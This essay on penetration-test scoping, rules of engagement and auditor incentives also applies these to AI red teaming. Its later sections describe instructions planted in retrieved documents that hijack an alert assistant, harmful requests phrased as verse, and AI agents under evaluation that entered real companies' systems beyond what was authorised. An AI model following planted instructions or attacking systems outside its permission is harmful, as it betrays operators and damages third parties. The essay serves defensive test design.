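The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests, in which testers successfully used 469 tactics, an average of 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were ordinary. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, and some firms gave service accounts (accounts used by programs) more permissions than they needed. Help desks failed to check who was calling, and alarms were badly tuned. Some networks did not separate critical systems from each other, or development systems from live ones.

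The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, a malicious insider or social engineering. A PCI DSS test can leave out social engineering. These scenarios seem a sensible choice, because Target's intruders had entered with a supplier's login.

The summary also gives a small example of why someone other than the firm should do the checking. When firms rated the maturity of their own threat intelligence, their scores exceeded the targets in every category.

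It is harder to say whether CBEST has made banks safer. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) marked the programme's tenth anniversary, and a year later testers were still getting in with badly stored passwords. Perhaps the firms in the 2025 group were new to the programme, or had fixed earlier weaknesses and developed new ones. The Bank of England warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place. It published no breach rates, and no results for firms that had only ordinary tests. The 13 tests do show that a wide scope and enough time uncover serious weaknesses in heavily regulated firms, most of which must already have had many penetration tests.

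### The directory server under each set of rules

The table follows the retailer's directory server through the different rules. The last row treats the retailer as a large bank.

| Rules | Who settles the scope | Is the directory server a target? | How often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS guidance, 2008 | The retailer, once the assessor has verified segmentation | Probably not | Yearly, if at all |
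| PCI DSS guidance, 2015 and 2017 | The retailer, though the tester and assessor can object | Yes, if the retailer lists it as critical | Yearly, and after a significant change |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | The retailer, though the assessor checks | Yes, if the retailer lists it as critical | Yearly, and after a significant change |
| DORA | The bank proposes and the authority approves | Yes, if it supports a function in scope and lies on the testers' route | At least every three years |

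Under DORA, an authority's approval makes it harder to hide a system from the test, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at that system closely. Threat-led testers pursue a flag by whatever approved route works. If a supplier's connection leads to the payment records, they may capture every flag without trying a password on the directory server, and a test that cost hundreds of thousands of euros would miss the old backup account. A PCI DSS tester with the server on the list has to examine it. A large bank that takes cards needs both kinds of test.

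The interval is also much longer. *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial reference site, gives the maximum as three years, and a network can change a lot in that time.

### The other eleven months

Suppose the retailer makes a material change to its payment systems on the first of every month, and a tester examines the January version. From February the retailer runs a system nobody has tested, so the live system matches the tested one for one month in twelve, or about 8 per cent of the year. With a test every six months, the interval PCI DSS has set for service providers' segmentation since February 2018 (PCI Security Standards Council, 2017), the match rises to two months in twelve. On a three-year cycle it would be one month in 36. A bank that changed its systems as often would do so nearly three times during the 12-week attack itself.

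These figures are harsh, because a changed system still has a lot in common with the old one. If each monthly change replaced 5 per cent of the components, 57 per cent of those tested in January would still be in place in December. But nobody could tell from the January report whether the dangerous weakness was in those components or in the new ones. Organisations drift out of compliance in a similar way. Sosa and colleagues cite a Verizon report in which only 14.3 per cent of organisations stayed compliant with PCI DSS throughout 2023, about half the share in 2019.

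The obvious fix is to test after each change. In 2008 the PCI Security Standards Council recommended testing all upgrades as good practice but required it only for significant ones, and said it could not define "significant" because networks differ so much. Its rule of thumb was that a change is significant if it could affect or allow access to card data. Replacing the directory server counts under that rule.

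Cost is the main obstacle. Repeating the retailer's 80-hour test every month would mean paying for 960 hours a year. One full test plus eight hours on each of the other 11 changes would take 168 hours, roughly double what the retailer pays for now. That seems affordable, but the retailer decides which changes count, and it saves a day's fees each time it calls one minor. Small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them triggering a test. A stricter rule could set the threshold in advance, for example by requiring a new test after any change to logins and after every fifth change of any other kind.

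Tests triggered by changes have another weakness, because a system can become less secure without being changed. If someone publishes a new way to attack the firewall, the retailer's network immediately becomes less secure. Software that runs known attacks every day can detect this soon after its makers add the new attack. It also checks sooner for flaws that the client introduces. If a flaw appears on a random day, the next test is six months away on average with yearly testing, but only half a day away with daily testing.

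That advantage applies only to flaws the software can recognise. The commercial scanners that certified BuggyCart could have run every hour and still missed its SQL injection flaws. Continuous testing therefore improves timing more than depth. A speaker quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* dismissed even CBEST tests as "limited point in time assessments". He recommended combining automated testing, attention to current threats and monitoring of repairs, with outside tests as a supplement. His criticism is fair, but automated tools probably would not have found that a help desk could be persuaded to reset a password.

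Bug bounties use human ingenuity without fixed dates. The company invites outsiders to attack its systems at any time and pays for each valid weakness they report. Since it pays only for results, it doesn't have to worry about a tester who stops early, but it doesn't know what the outsiders looked at. A month without reports may mean that the system is secure or that the hunters were busy with a company that pays more. The company still writes the scope, and few retailers would invite strangers to attack a directory server inside the office network, so a bounty suits the web shop much better.

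Each method covers a different gap, so a sensible schedule combines them. The retailer could have a full test every year, a short one after each material change, daily automated attacks, and a bug bounty for the systems it exposes to the internet. Only the first two would satisfy Requirement 11.4.

### Writing the scope of an AI test

An AI developer could borrow the scope rules without waiting for a regulator. The assistant that summarises security alerts is a useful example, because a test of its underlying model alone would have missed the planted instruction. A scope that covered the system in use would have to name:

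- the exact version of the model, and the standing instructions its operator gives it
- the documents and other data it can retrieve, and who can add to them
- the tools it can use, such as one that changes an alert's priority, and what permissions it has
- the safeguards around it, including filters and any step at which a person must approve an action

From this list, a reader can tell that a test of last spring's model with no tools attached is weak evidence about the product on sale today. The list also shows how an attacker is likely to get in. If any supplier can send a document that the assistant will later retrieve, the tester should send one too.

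The scope should state whether the safeguards were on. For penetration tests, the PCI Security Standards Council encourages clients to stop their automatic defences from blocking the tester, because the aim is to learn whether the services behind those defences could withstand an attack if the defences failed. AI red teamers could do the same by testing with the filters off. But a developer also needs to know how the complete product behaves, so it should test both ways and report the results separately.

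An AI developer that writes its own list of risks will tend to include the dangers it has thought of and has some hope of controlling. DORA addresses this by requiring the bank to draft the list, explain every exclusion, and get an official's approval. AI developers could easily copy the first two requirements. They could list every serious misuse they know of, say which ones they didn't test, and give their reasons. A reader could then see, for example, that a developer left out attacks in languages other than English because it had no testers who spoke them.

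The third part needs someone with the power to refuse. A bank can't ignore its supervisor, but most AI developers have no equivalent. A weaker version would let a government institute, a large customer or a group of outside researchers add a fixed number of risks, perhaps five, which the developer must either test or decline in writing. The number needs a limit because anyone can think of another danger, and there wouldn't be time to test them all. The outsiders may know less than the developer about what the model can do, but they have no product to launch and may know more about where people will use the model. A hospital, for example, could add risks that would not occur to an engineer.

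### Segmentation around a model

Under PCI DSS, a client can shrink the test by proving that a compromised machine could do no harm. The same idea works for an AI system if something outside the model limits what it can do. Suppose the alert assistant can recommend lowering an alert's priority, but separate software blocks any change until a human analyst approves it. The tester should assume that the attacker has full control of the model. The tester writes the assistant's output by hand, tries every action its permissions allow, and checks whether any alert changes without approval. If none does, the company can replace the model without repeating that part of the test, just as the retailer can replace an isolated warehouse computer.

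Even with the barrier, a hijacked assistant could write a misleading summary that persuades the analyst to approve the downgrade, and an analyst who sees 200 requests a day may approve them all. The attacker would be using the model for social engineering, so leaving people out of the test makes little sense in this setting.

Shared components deserve as much suspicion as the retailer's directory server. If an assistant that handles alerts and one that handles job applications draw on the same document store, an instruction hidden in a CV could reach the one that handles alerts, even though the two may look separate. As with firewalls, someone has to attack the barrier to test it. An environment described as isolated may not be isolated in practice. OpenAI disclosed, for example, that a misconfigured evaluation had let its models reach the public internet.

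A model has no internal equivalent of network segmentation. Training spreads what it learns across the same enormous set of numbers, and nobody knows how to isolate the chemistry of explosives from school chemistry. An instruction such as "never discuss weapons" doesn't segment the model either, because it arrives as text in the same stream as the attacker's text, and the model may follow the attacker's instead. A developer therefore can't declare poetry out of scope on the grounds that poems are harmless, because someone may ask in verse for instructions for making explosives.

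A separate filter outside the model can read its answers and block most of the harmful ones, but it misses some, so a tester has to keep trying to get past it. When the words themselves do the harm, as when a chatbot encourages a distressed user, limiting the model's permissions can't prevent that harm once the user has read them. A model that anyone can download has no dependable barrier, since the person running it can remove whatever the developer put around it. Tests of these systems can't be narrowed much and have to cover the model's behaviour as broadly as time allows.

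### Which updates need a new test?

AI products often change more than once a month, so a yearly test would match the live system for even less of the year than the retailer's did. The developer also has the same reason as the retailer to call a change minor. It would help to decide which kinds of change count as minor before a launch date depends on the decision.

A new or retrained model should trigger a full test, because training can alter behaviour nobody meant to change. Removing a safeguard should also trigger a full test. A new tool, a new source of documents or wider permissions could trigger a shorter test of whatever the change makes possible. For example, if the alert assistant can now send email, the tester should check whether a planted instruction can make it send confidential alerts to a stranger. After small edits to the assistant's standing instructions, the developer could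 replay the attacks saved from earlier tests.

Suppose a product has 40 updates in a year. Two bring a new model and each get a 200-hour full test, six bring new tools or data and each get a shorter test of 40 hours, and 32 are small edits that each get a one-hour replay. The developer needs 672 hours of testing, compared with 8,000 if every update got a full test.

Replaying an attack takes much less work here than in a network, where a person usually has to repeat at least part of it. Software can send the same planted instruction to the new version 300 times in about an hour. This catches updates that reopen an old weakness, but like any file of old prompts, it can miss new attacks. A developer should therefore also run a new test when outsiders publish a new kind of attack, or when someone misuses the product in a way the last test didn't cover, even if the product hasn't changed.

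The company that runs the alert assistant may not know when the model has changed. If it rents the model from a developer, the model name it uses may always point to the latest version, so the model could change without anyone at the company touching the system. The company could insist on a fixed version, and on notice before the developer withdraws it, so that it has time to test the replacement. Without such an agreement, it can replay its saved attacks every day and treat any sudden difference in the results as a sign that the model may have changed.

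## What can rules of engagement fix?

The invented retailer's tester guessed a password, made himself an administrator and logged in to a payment server. Without the retailer's permission, he could have gone to prison for this. That permission is in the rules of engagement. NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines them as detailed guidelines and constraints for a security test. The parties agree on them before the test starts, and the rules authorize the testers to carry out defined activities without asking again each time.

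NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) distinguishes rules of engagement from an ordinary assessment plan. A plan covers the scope, who may test, the logistics, how to handle sensitive data, and what to do if something goes wrong. Rules of engagement cover all of this and also authorise actions that the client's policies normally forbid, such as attacking its systems.

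### What the document has to settle

NIST's guide includes a template, and the PCI Security Standards Council lists questions to settle in its 2015 guidance. Put together, they suggest that a usable document needs at least these clauses:

- Signatures from the leader of the test team, the client's senior management, and anyone else who owns part of the target.
- The systems the tester may attack, and a list of those nobody may touch, such as a payroll database the client can't risk losing.
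- The methods the tester may use, how far an attack may go, and what is forbidden.
- The dates and hours of the test, and the network addresses the tester will work from, so that the client can tell the tester from a real attacker.
- Names and phone numbers on both sides, with substitutes, and the name of whoever must inform the police or other outsiders, if anyone should.
- What the tester must do with passwords, card numbers and other sensitive data, during the test and afterwards.
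- What happens if the tester damages something or meets a real intruder, and who can stop and restart the test.
- Who can approve a departure from the rules, normally in writing.

The clause about real intruders is easy to forget. Suppose the retailer's tester gets into the directory server and finds a stranger already using the old backup account. If he carries on, he may destroy evidence, and the retailer's staff may mistake the stranger's work for his. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests stopping the test and starting the client's normal response to a break-in. NIST recommends that testers at least leave the affected systems alone until the client has dealt with them. It also recommends logging every command, with the time and the machines involved, so that the client can later separate the testers' actions from an attacker's. A tester might have faced this situation at Heartland,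 where intruders spent months in the network.

The Council wants testers to prove only that they could reach sensitive data. Opening one card record proves this to the retailer as well as copying 100,000 would. Testers must protect any card data they obtain as PCI DSS requires of everyone else. The client should also decide in advance whether it wants a list of every password the tester collected, because attackers would want to steal that list.

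The client can't always give permission alone. NIST says that if part of the client's network sits on another company's equipment, that company usually has to consent in writing too. Under the Council's guidance, a client must get its hosting provider's approval before the test if the hosting contract requires it. NIST also says testers should check for themselves that the public addresses on their list belong to the client, since one mistyped digit could lead them to test someone else's system.

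NIST also suggests a one- or two-page summary that testers can show to people who challenge them. If the test includes entering buildings, testers should carry a signed form with contact details to show guards or the police. NIST recommends involving lawyers in every intrusive test, partly to settle who pays for any damage.

### How the same document can weaken a test

SANS offers a worksheet for writing rules of engagement and warns that getting them wrong leads to "a low-value pen test at best". But most clauses that make a test safer can also make it shallower, though there is usually a good reason for including them.

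Rules of engagement can set the hours of testing. NIST says it may be prudent to test a busy site in the evening. If the retailer allowed attacks only from ten at night until two in the morning, ten nights would give its tester 40 hours instead of 80. He would also be testing with the tills closed and few people logged in, and would learn little about how the daytime staff respond to an attack.

Bans on methods can do more damage to a test. The retailer might have forbidden password guessing because too many wrong guesses can lock employees out of their accounts. Its tester would then have missed the old backup account, even though everyone had followed the rules.

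The subtlest problem is deciding when to stop. The PCI Security Standards Council advises the client and tester to agree on "success criteria", which define when the test is complete and let the client limit its depth. One of its examples is the compromise of the domain that privileged users rely on, which here means control of the directory server. The retailer's tester gained that control on the fourth day. If the test had ended there, six of its ten working days would have gone unused, and nobody would have shown that the route led to a payment server or looked for a second route. Stopping at that point is reasonable, because an administrator can break almost anything. But the rules could require the tester to stop pursuing that route and spend the remaining days on others.

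The client also has to decide whether to act on findings reported during the test, and the Council wants that decided beforehand. If the tester reports the backup account on day four and the retailer deletes it within the hour, the retailer is safer, but the tester can't find out what the account gives access to.

Rules of engagement can help with one of the old complaints, that everyone knows when the test is coming. NIST says administrators sometimes tighten their settings for a test and loosen them afterwards, and it recommends giving them no notice. If the rules name the few people who may know about the test, the client can keep it secret from everyone else without leaving the tester unprotected. The rules help much less with the other complaints. Even well-written rules can limit the test to two addresses. They also don't change who pays the tester, and a tester with permission to try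 anything may still try only the usual attacks.

### Midnight at the courthouse

Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, police answered an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa. They found Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, two penetration testers from Coalfire. The state's court system, the Iowa Judicial Branch, had hired Coalfire to test the security of its computers and buildings.

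The two men had a contract, rules of engagement and a letter of authorisation. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the contract let them impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not force doors open or interfere with alarms. Lockpicking was also allowed, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a nonpartisan summary of a hearing. Permission to pick locks but not force doors left room for an argument about a door the testers had opened by slipping a tool through the crack.

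The two sides disagreed even more about the hours. The testers later sued, and in their *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) they said the rules allowed physical attacks "during the day and evening", meaning from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. Mountain Time. (Coalfire's headquarters in Colorado is on Mountain Time, while Iowa is on Central Time.) Court officials told the senators that any test outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. needed their approval, that they knew of no request for it, and that they had never expected anyone to enter a building at night.

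The officials' surprise is a little hard to believe fully. On the morning before the arrest, a Judicial Branch employee had congratulated the testers on getting into the branch's own building undetected. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says the client had specifically asked the testers to focus on covert entry after hours. But the officials also had a plausible explanation for the confusion. Coalfire had drafted the 2019 contract from documents used for a 2015 test, which took place during business hours and involved no break-ins. None of the Judicial Branch's lawyers had reviewed the contract.

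The testers' court filing gives the fullest account of the night. It relies heavily on body-camera footage, but it is one side's version. The testers found a door unlocked, shut it, and got in again. They deliberately set off the alarm to see whether anyone would come, and waited for the police. They gave the officers who arrived their identification and the letter. A sergeant phoned one of the letter's signatories, who confirmed that they were working for the courts. At 12:54 a deputy told them they could go, and they stayed to chat.

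Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived two minutes later. He asked the testers whether they realised the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts, and within ten minutes they were in handcuffs. KrebsOnSecurity, quoting a report in Ars Technica, gives other reasons for his doubts. He thought they had forced the door and tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One of the contacts on the letter had not answered the phone, and another had said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical intrusions.

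### Whose permission was it to give?

Leonard told other sheriffs in an email that the state "had no authority to authorize a break-in of this building", according to Security Today's *Men Arrested For Breaking Into Iowa Courthouse Were Hired to Conduct Security* (2019). He had a point, since the counties own and protect Iowa's courthouses and give the state courts space in them (Associated Press, 2019).

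An outside law firm investigated for the courts. Its report, which the Associated Press (2019) summarised on 10 October, found that the contract was ambiguous and nobody had supervised the tests properly, but that neither side had acted with ill intent. The courts appeared to have authority over security in the parts of a courthouse they oversee, but it was unclear whether that authority extended to the rest of the building. The investigators thought the greatest failure was that nobody had considered the counties.

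Coalfire should perhaps have known that court officials didn't control the courthouses. The officials had told the firm so in 2015, although they may not have repeated it in 2019. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that anyone testing a court system would expect it to control its own courthouse. He said that when a client's head of security provides a list of network addresses, the firm normally accepts this as enough, and that the firm was now asking when a lawyer should check. Chris Nickerson, who founded another testing firm, blamed poor planning and contract management for putting testers in danger.

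Following NIST's rule about written consent from other owners would have exposed the problem before anyone reached Adel. But the sheriff's office guards the courthouse, so asking the county for permission might have alerted the people whose response the test was meant to measure. The Judicial Branch had asked that nobody in local law enforcement be told. One senior county official could have signed the letter without telling the deputies on duty, much as a bank's control team keeps a threat-led test secret from the bank's defenders.

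There was also a safety reason for telling someone, because a letter doesn't protect a tester until somebody has read it. The sheriff of neighbouring Polk County, whose buildings Coalfire had also tested, told the senators that deputies who answer an alarm go inside assuming that a crime may be under way.

### Six years later

DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in jail. A magistrate raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said that nobody had told her the courts had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known all the facts. Prosecutors accused them of burglary and possessing burglar's tools, then reduced the charges to trespass, and dropped the case on 30 January 2020.

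The testers sued Dallas County and Leonard. The defendants agreed to pay $600,000 in a settlement on 21 January 2026, according to the testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. Diaz accused the Judicial Branch of distancing itself from the testers after the arrest, but it had legal immunity, so they could not hold it to account in court. He called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the courts.

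The settlement was a payment in return for dropping a lawsuit. It didn't decide whether a state court can authorise testers to enter a county's building at night, so the next firm to face that question can't rely on it. De Mercurio and Wynn regard the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised, and it is certainly a sign that the county did not want to risk a trial.

The most lasting effect may have been on later tests. On 10 October 2019 the Iowa Supreme Court sensibly ordered its administrators to have a lawyer review every testing contract and to consult sheriffs and other local officials. It also banned physical break-ins and any entry outside business hours. The new rules protect testers, deputies and the courts' reputation, partly by ruling out the test that found the unlocked door. De Mercurio and Wynn say that restrictions like these "create blind spots". They now work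 for a company that sells such tests, but they are right about this one, because a tester who visits at noon, when the door is supposed to be open, can't discover that somebody leaves it unlocked at midnight.

### Permission to test a model

An AI developer can give the testers it hires a signed agreement much like a penetration tester's. But many people who find flaws in public models have only the terms of use, which the developer writes alone and can change. For example, OpenAI has banned the attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data, so a researcher has to break the terms to check whether the flaw is still there.

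Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that terms written to prevent misuse also discourage honest research, because researchers fear being sued or losing their accounts. They asked the major developers to promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety research from legal action by the developer, and a technical one, which would protect researchers from having their accounts suspended. The technical safe harbour matters because a suspension can end a research project long before anyone files a lawsuit. Some developers give selected researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues considered these programmes a poor substitute, partly because the developer has too much influence over them.

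The proposal relies on voluntary promises, so it helps a tester only where the developer has written such a promise into its terms. The wording then matters as much as it did in Iowa. If the developer alone decides what counts as good faith, a researcher with an embarrassing finding has reason to worry. A better clause would describe the conduct it protects. It could cover anyone who tests only through their own account, keeps no more private data than they need as proof, and reports serious flaws to the developer before publishing them.

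Even a generous safe harbour covers only what the developer has the right to permit. The alert assistant may run on a rented model, belong to the company that uses it, and retrieve documents from that company's suppliers. The model's developer can promise not to sue someone who plants an instruction in one of those documents, but it can't give permission for the company or the supplier. The company and the supplier are in the same position as Dallas County, so the tester needs their signatures too.

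Several other clauses carry over with small changes. If a model produces working instructions for a dangerous weapon, the tester needs to know whom to call, who else may read the answer and where to store it, just as a penetration tester needs to know what to do with card numbers. The clause about real intruders also has an equivalent. If a tester examining the alert assistant's documents finds a planted instruction that nobody on the team wrote, the team should stop and tell the company, because it may have come from a real attacker.

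Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to borrow such procedures from security testing, and the case for doing so is strong here. Any penetration tester would find the contract for a test of the alert assistant familiar. Borrowing the procedures becomes difficult when the attacker in the test is itself an AI system.

### When the tester is a model

To test whether their models can break into computers, developers give them targets to attack. The model works as an agent, choosing and carrying out a long series of actions with little human help. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under evaluation had entered the systems of real companies. Irregular, an outside contractor, helped run some of these tests.

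A developer can authorise its model to attack a target that the developer has built or hired for the purpose, but neither the developer nor its contractor can authorise an attack on anybody else. A company that finds an intruder in its network has to investigate even if the intruder took nothing. It has no reason to suspect an AI evaluation, and there is no tester on site with a letter showing that the intrusion is an authorised test.

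Rules of engagement work on human testers because the testers understand them and have a lot to lose. DeMercurio and Wynn waited for the police, showed their letter and offered to open a laptop with the contract on it. They could also distinguish the courthouse from the building next door. A penetration tester who follows a link to a page with an unfamiliar company's name is likely to stop and make a phone call, because he knows he could lose his job or go to jail if he continues.

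A model can receive the same rules as text, and it may follow them nearly every time, but the threat of arrest doesn't deter it from breaking them. It can also misread the rules or lose track of them during a long task. If it has been told that everything it meets is part of an exercise, a real company's network will look like part of the exercise too.

Scale makes occasional mistakes much more serious. Suppose a model stays within the rules in 99.9 per cent of runs, and a developer carries out 5,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that the model breaks the rules at least once is more than 99 per cent. So the developer needs to build the limits into the test environment, where they apply whatever the model does:

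| Rule for a human tester | Equivalent control for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Attack only the listed systems | The network blocks every connection except those to listed systems |
| Leave excluded systems alone | The environment contains no route to them and no passwords that work on them |
| Work only during agreed hours | The environment shuts down when the time is up |
| Stop and phone if something unexpected happens | An alarm halts the run and alerts a person, who decides whether it may continue |
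| Don't keep sensitive data | The targets contain only made-up data, and staff wipe them afterwards |
| Log every command | A separate system, which the agent can't alter, records everything |

As with segmentation, someone has to check these controls before the first run and after every change, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

The written document still has to bind the people who run the test, particularly when a developer and a contractor share the work. Each might assume that the other has cut off the model's internet access, much as Coalfire and the Judicial Branch each assumed that somebody had dealt with the question of the courthouse. The agreement should name the person who checks the isolation, the person who watches the runs and can stop them, and the person who calls an outside company if the model gets into its systems. It should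 also specify who pays for that company's investigation.

Strict containment limits what a test can show, just as the retailer's night-time hours did. Testers can't see what a model would do with internet access if it has none, and a network full of invented employees may give the model clues that it is being tested. A developer could make the test more realistic by building copies of common websites and services inside the sealed environment. It could also ask a real company to volunteer as a target, with signed permission, a list of excluded systems and staff ready to cut the connection. Either would cost more than an ordinary evaluation. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to connect the model to the real internet instead and rely on an instruction to behave.

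## Can qualifications and independent payment stop testers from pleasing the client?

Rules of engagement define what a tester may do, but they can't make him try hard. A tester who overlooks the retailer's old backup account may not know how to find it, or may have learned that this client prefers short reports. Exams and certificates address skill, but the penetration testing industry has done much less about the incentive to please, which depends on who chooses and pays the tester. The best evidence on this incentive comes from pollution audits of Indian factories.

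### What the exams examine

The Offensive Security Certified Professional, or OSCP, is one of the best-known certificates for individual testers. Candidates get just under 24 hours to break into a small group of unfamiliar machines, and another 24 hours to write a report. CREST, a British non-profit body, sets written and practical exams at several levels, and accredits testing firms after reviewing their methods, policies and insurance. Under CHECK, a British government scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre approves firms to test public-sector systems and critical infrastructure, and requires their team leaders to be formally qualified. For years, a pass in certain CREST exams counted towards that qualification.

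The PCI Security Standards Council names all three as examples in its 2015 guidance, but adds that it doesn't validate or endorse any of them. It treats a certificate as a possible sign of competence, but not enough to make someone qualified. The client should also ask how long the tester has worked, whether he has tested networks of a similar size, and which of the client's technologies he knows. A first-year tester may still be suitable if his employer trains its staff and checks their work. Someone who has managed or developed a technology may also be suitable, even if he has never tested it. The retailer might do well to hire a former directory server administrator, who would know how often old accounts linger.

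A client who wants a clean report won't ask these questions, or will use the answers to avoid the best candidates. Exams also test people under unusual conditions. An OSCP candidate searches as hard as he can because he fails if he finds too little, but on a client's network he may satisfy everyone by finding two vulnerabilities and stopping early.

The BuggyCart experiment is a rough check on whether official approval goes with better work, although it tested scanners instead of human testers. Each of the four Council-approved services left fewer flaws in the shop than either of the two unapproved ones. If approval had nothing to do with quality, this would happen by chance one time in 15, so it is only mild evidence for approval.

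### The leaked exam notes

In August 2020 somebody posted hundreds of files on GitHub. Many carried the name of NCC Group, a large British testing firm and CREST member, and some described CREST's exams. *NCC Group's internal training data*, in Computing, quotes one file that offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". CREST replied that the files seemed to be mainly internal training material and that its current exams were unaffected.

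Some people in the industry doubted that CREST could investigate one of its own prominent members. According to The Register's *CREST exam cheat-sheet scandal* (2020), CREST's chairman stepped aside temporarily and the organisation appointed a former police officer to run the inquiry, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

After a year-long inquiry, CREST concluded that one or more NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct in exam-related activities on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. It held the firm "vicariously responsible" as their employer, and also found breaches of the agreements that candidates sign to keep the exams secret, according to Vumetric's *Slap on wrist for NCC Group over CREST exam-cheating scandal* (2021). PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* reports that CREST considered only 25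 of the files a problem, and that nobody established who had posted them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (2021), by contrast, attributes the posting to NCC Group employees.

NCC Group (2021) stressed the inquiry's milder findings. The practices had not continued after 2014, and the inquiry found no evidence that the firm had known about them or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. NCC Group had an obvious interest in the last finding, which is weak reassurance because the investigators were looking for evidence at least six years after the events, and someone who has studied a copy of an exam will presumably do better in it.

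CREST updated its exams and agreed to rewrite its secrecy agreements. The affair shows that an accreditor can have the same conflict of interest as a tester. CREST examines its member firms' staff, so a strict ruling against a large member is awkward for CREST, much as a harsh report is awkward for a tester who hopes to be hired again next year. The affair doesn't show that most certified testers cheated or were bad at their jobs.

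### Independent of whom?

PCI DSS requires testers to be organisationally independent of the people who manage the target, but not of the company that pays for the test. An outside firm therefore fully meets the requirement even though it wants the same client to hire it again next year.

Suppose the retailer pays its tester 20,000 a year, of which 5,000 is profit, and would normally rehire the firm for another five years. An unwelcome report puts 25,000 of profit at risk. A tester who searches less thoroughly loses nothing unless somebody notices. Even after a breach, it may be impossible to tell whether the tester missed the weakness despite a thorough search, because good testers miss things too.

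Assessors have the same incentive, and in March 2016 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), began looking into it. It ordered nine firms that assess companies against PCI DSS, including Mandiant, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Verizon's security business, to explain how they worked (FTC, 2016). It also requested sample assessments and details of other services the firms sold, such as forensic investigations after a breach. According to the law firm blog Data Protection Report (2016), the questions covered bidding, staffing and the share of clients each assessor found compliant. JD Supra reports that the FTC also asked how much of each firm's revenue came from compliance assessments, and whether clients could comment on draft reports.

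A high pass rate alone would prove little, since a client can fix faults before the assessor signs. But the FTC would have had reason for suspicion if the firms that depended most on assessments also passed the most clients and let them edit the drafts. Nilson Report (2016), a payments newsletter, noted that the FTC was not responding to a complaint or preparing legal action. The inquiry seems to have produced little public record beyond its questions, so it can't show whether payment affected the assessments.

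### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists (2013) tested almost exactly this problem in pollution auditing, working with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain polluting factories there had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution.

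The state already had the usual safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were apparently reporting readings they had never taken.

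The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the economists changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The economists call these visits back-checks.
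- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reforms cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent.

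Better auditors can't explain the change. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the same firms reported more truthfully where the factory neither chose nor paid them, so the firms evidently already had the skill to do so.

Six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average.) The average reduction was modest, but the dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

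The economists also tried sending government inspectors to some factories more often. They gave preliminary results in a report to a funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Inspections roughly doubled, from two a year to four, and the regulator cited more factories for violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. Similarly, requiring more compliance tests may not be enough to fix weak testing.

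The four reforms were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown. Duflo and colleagues think each reform depended on the others. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. If factories chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win work, even with back-checks. Random assignment would also fail if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

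### A pool for penetration tests

Banks or card brands could run a similar pool for merchants. If each test costs 20,000 and a second firm repeats a random fifth of the tests at full price, each merchant would pay 24,000 into the pool, 20 per cent more than for a single test. The pool's operator should choose testers at random from those who know the client's kind of system, and should let clients object to a tester who also works for a competitor.

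Back-checks are harder in security. Pollution has a true level that a second engineer can measure with the same equipment, but two excellent penetration testers may find different holes. If the second team finds the old backup account that the first missed, the first may have been unlucky.

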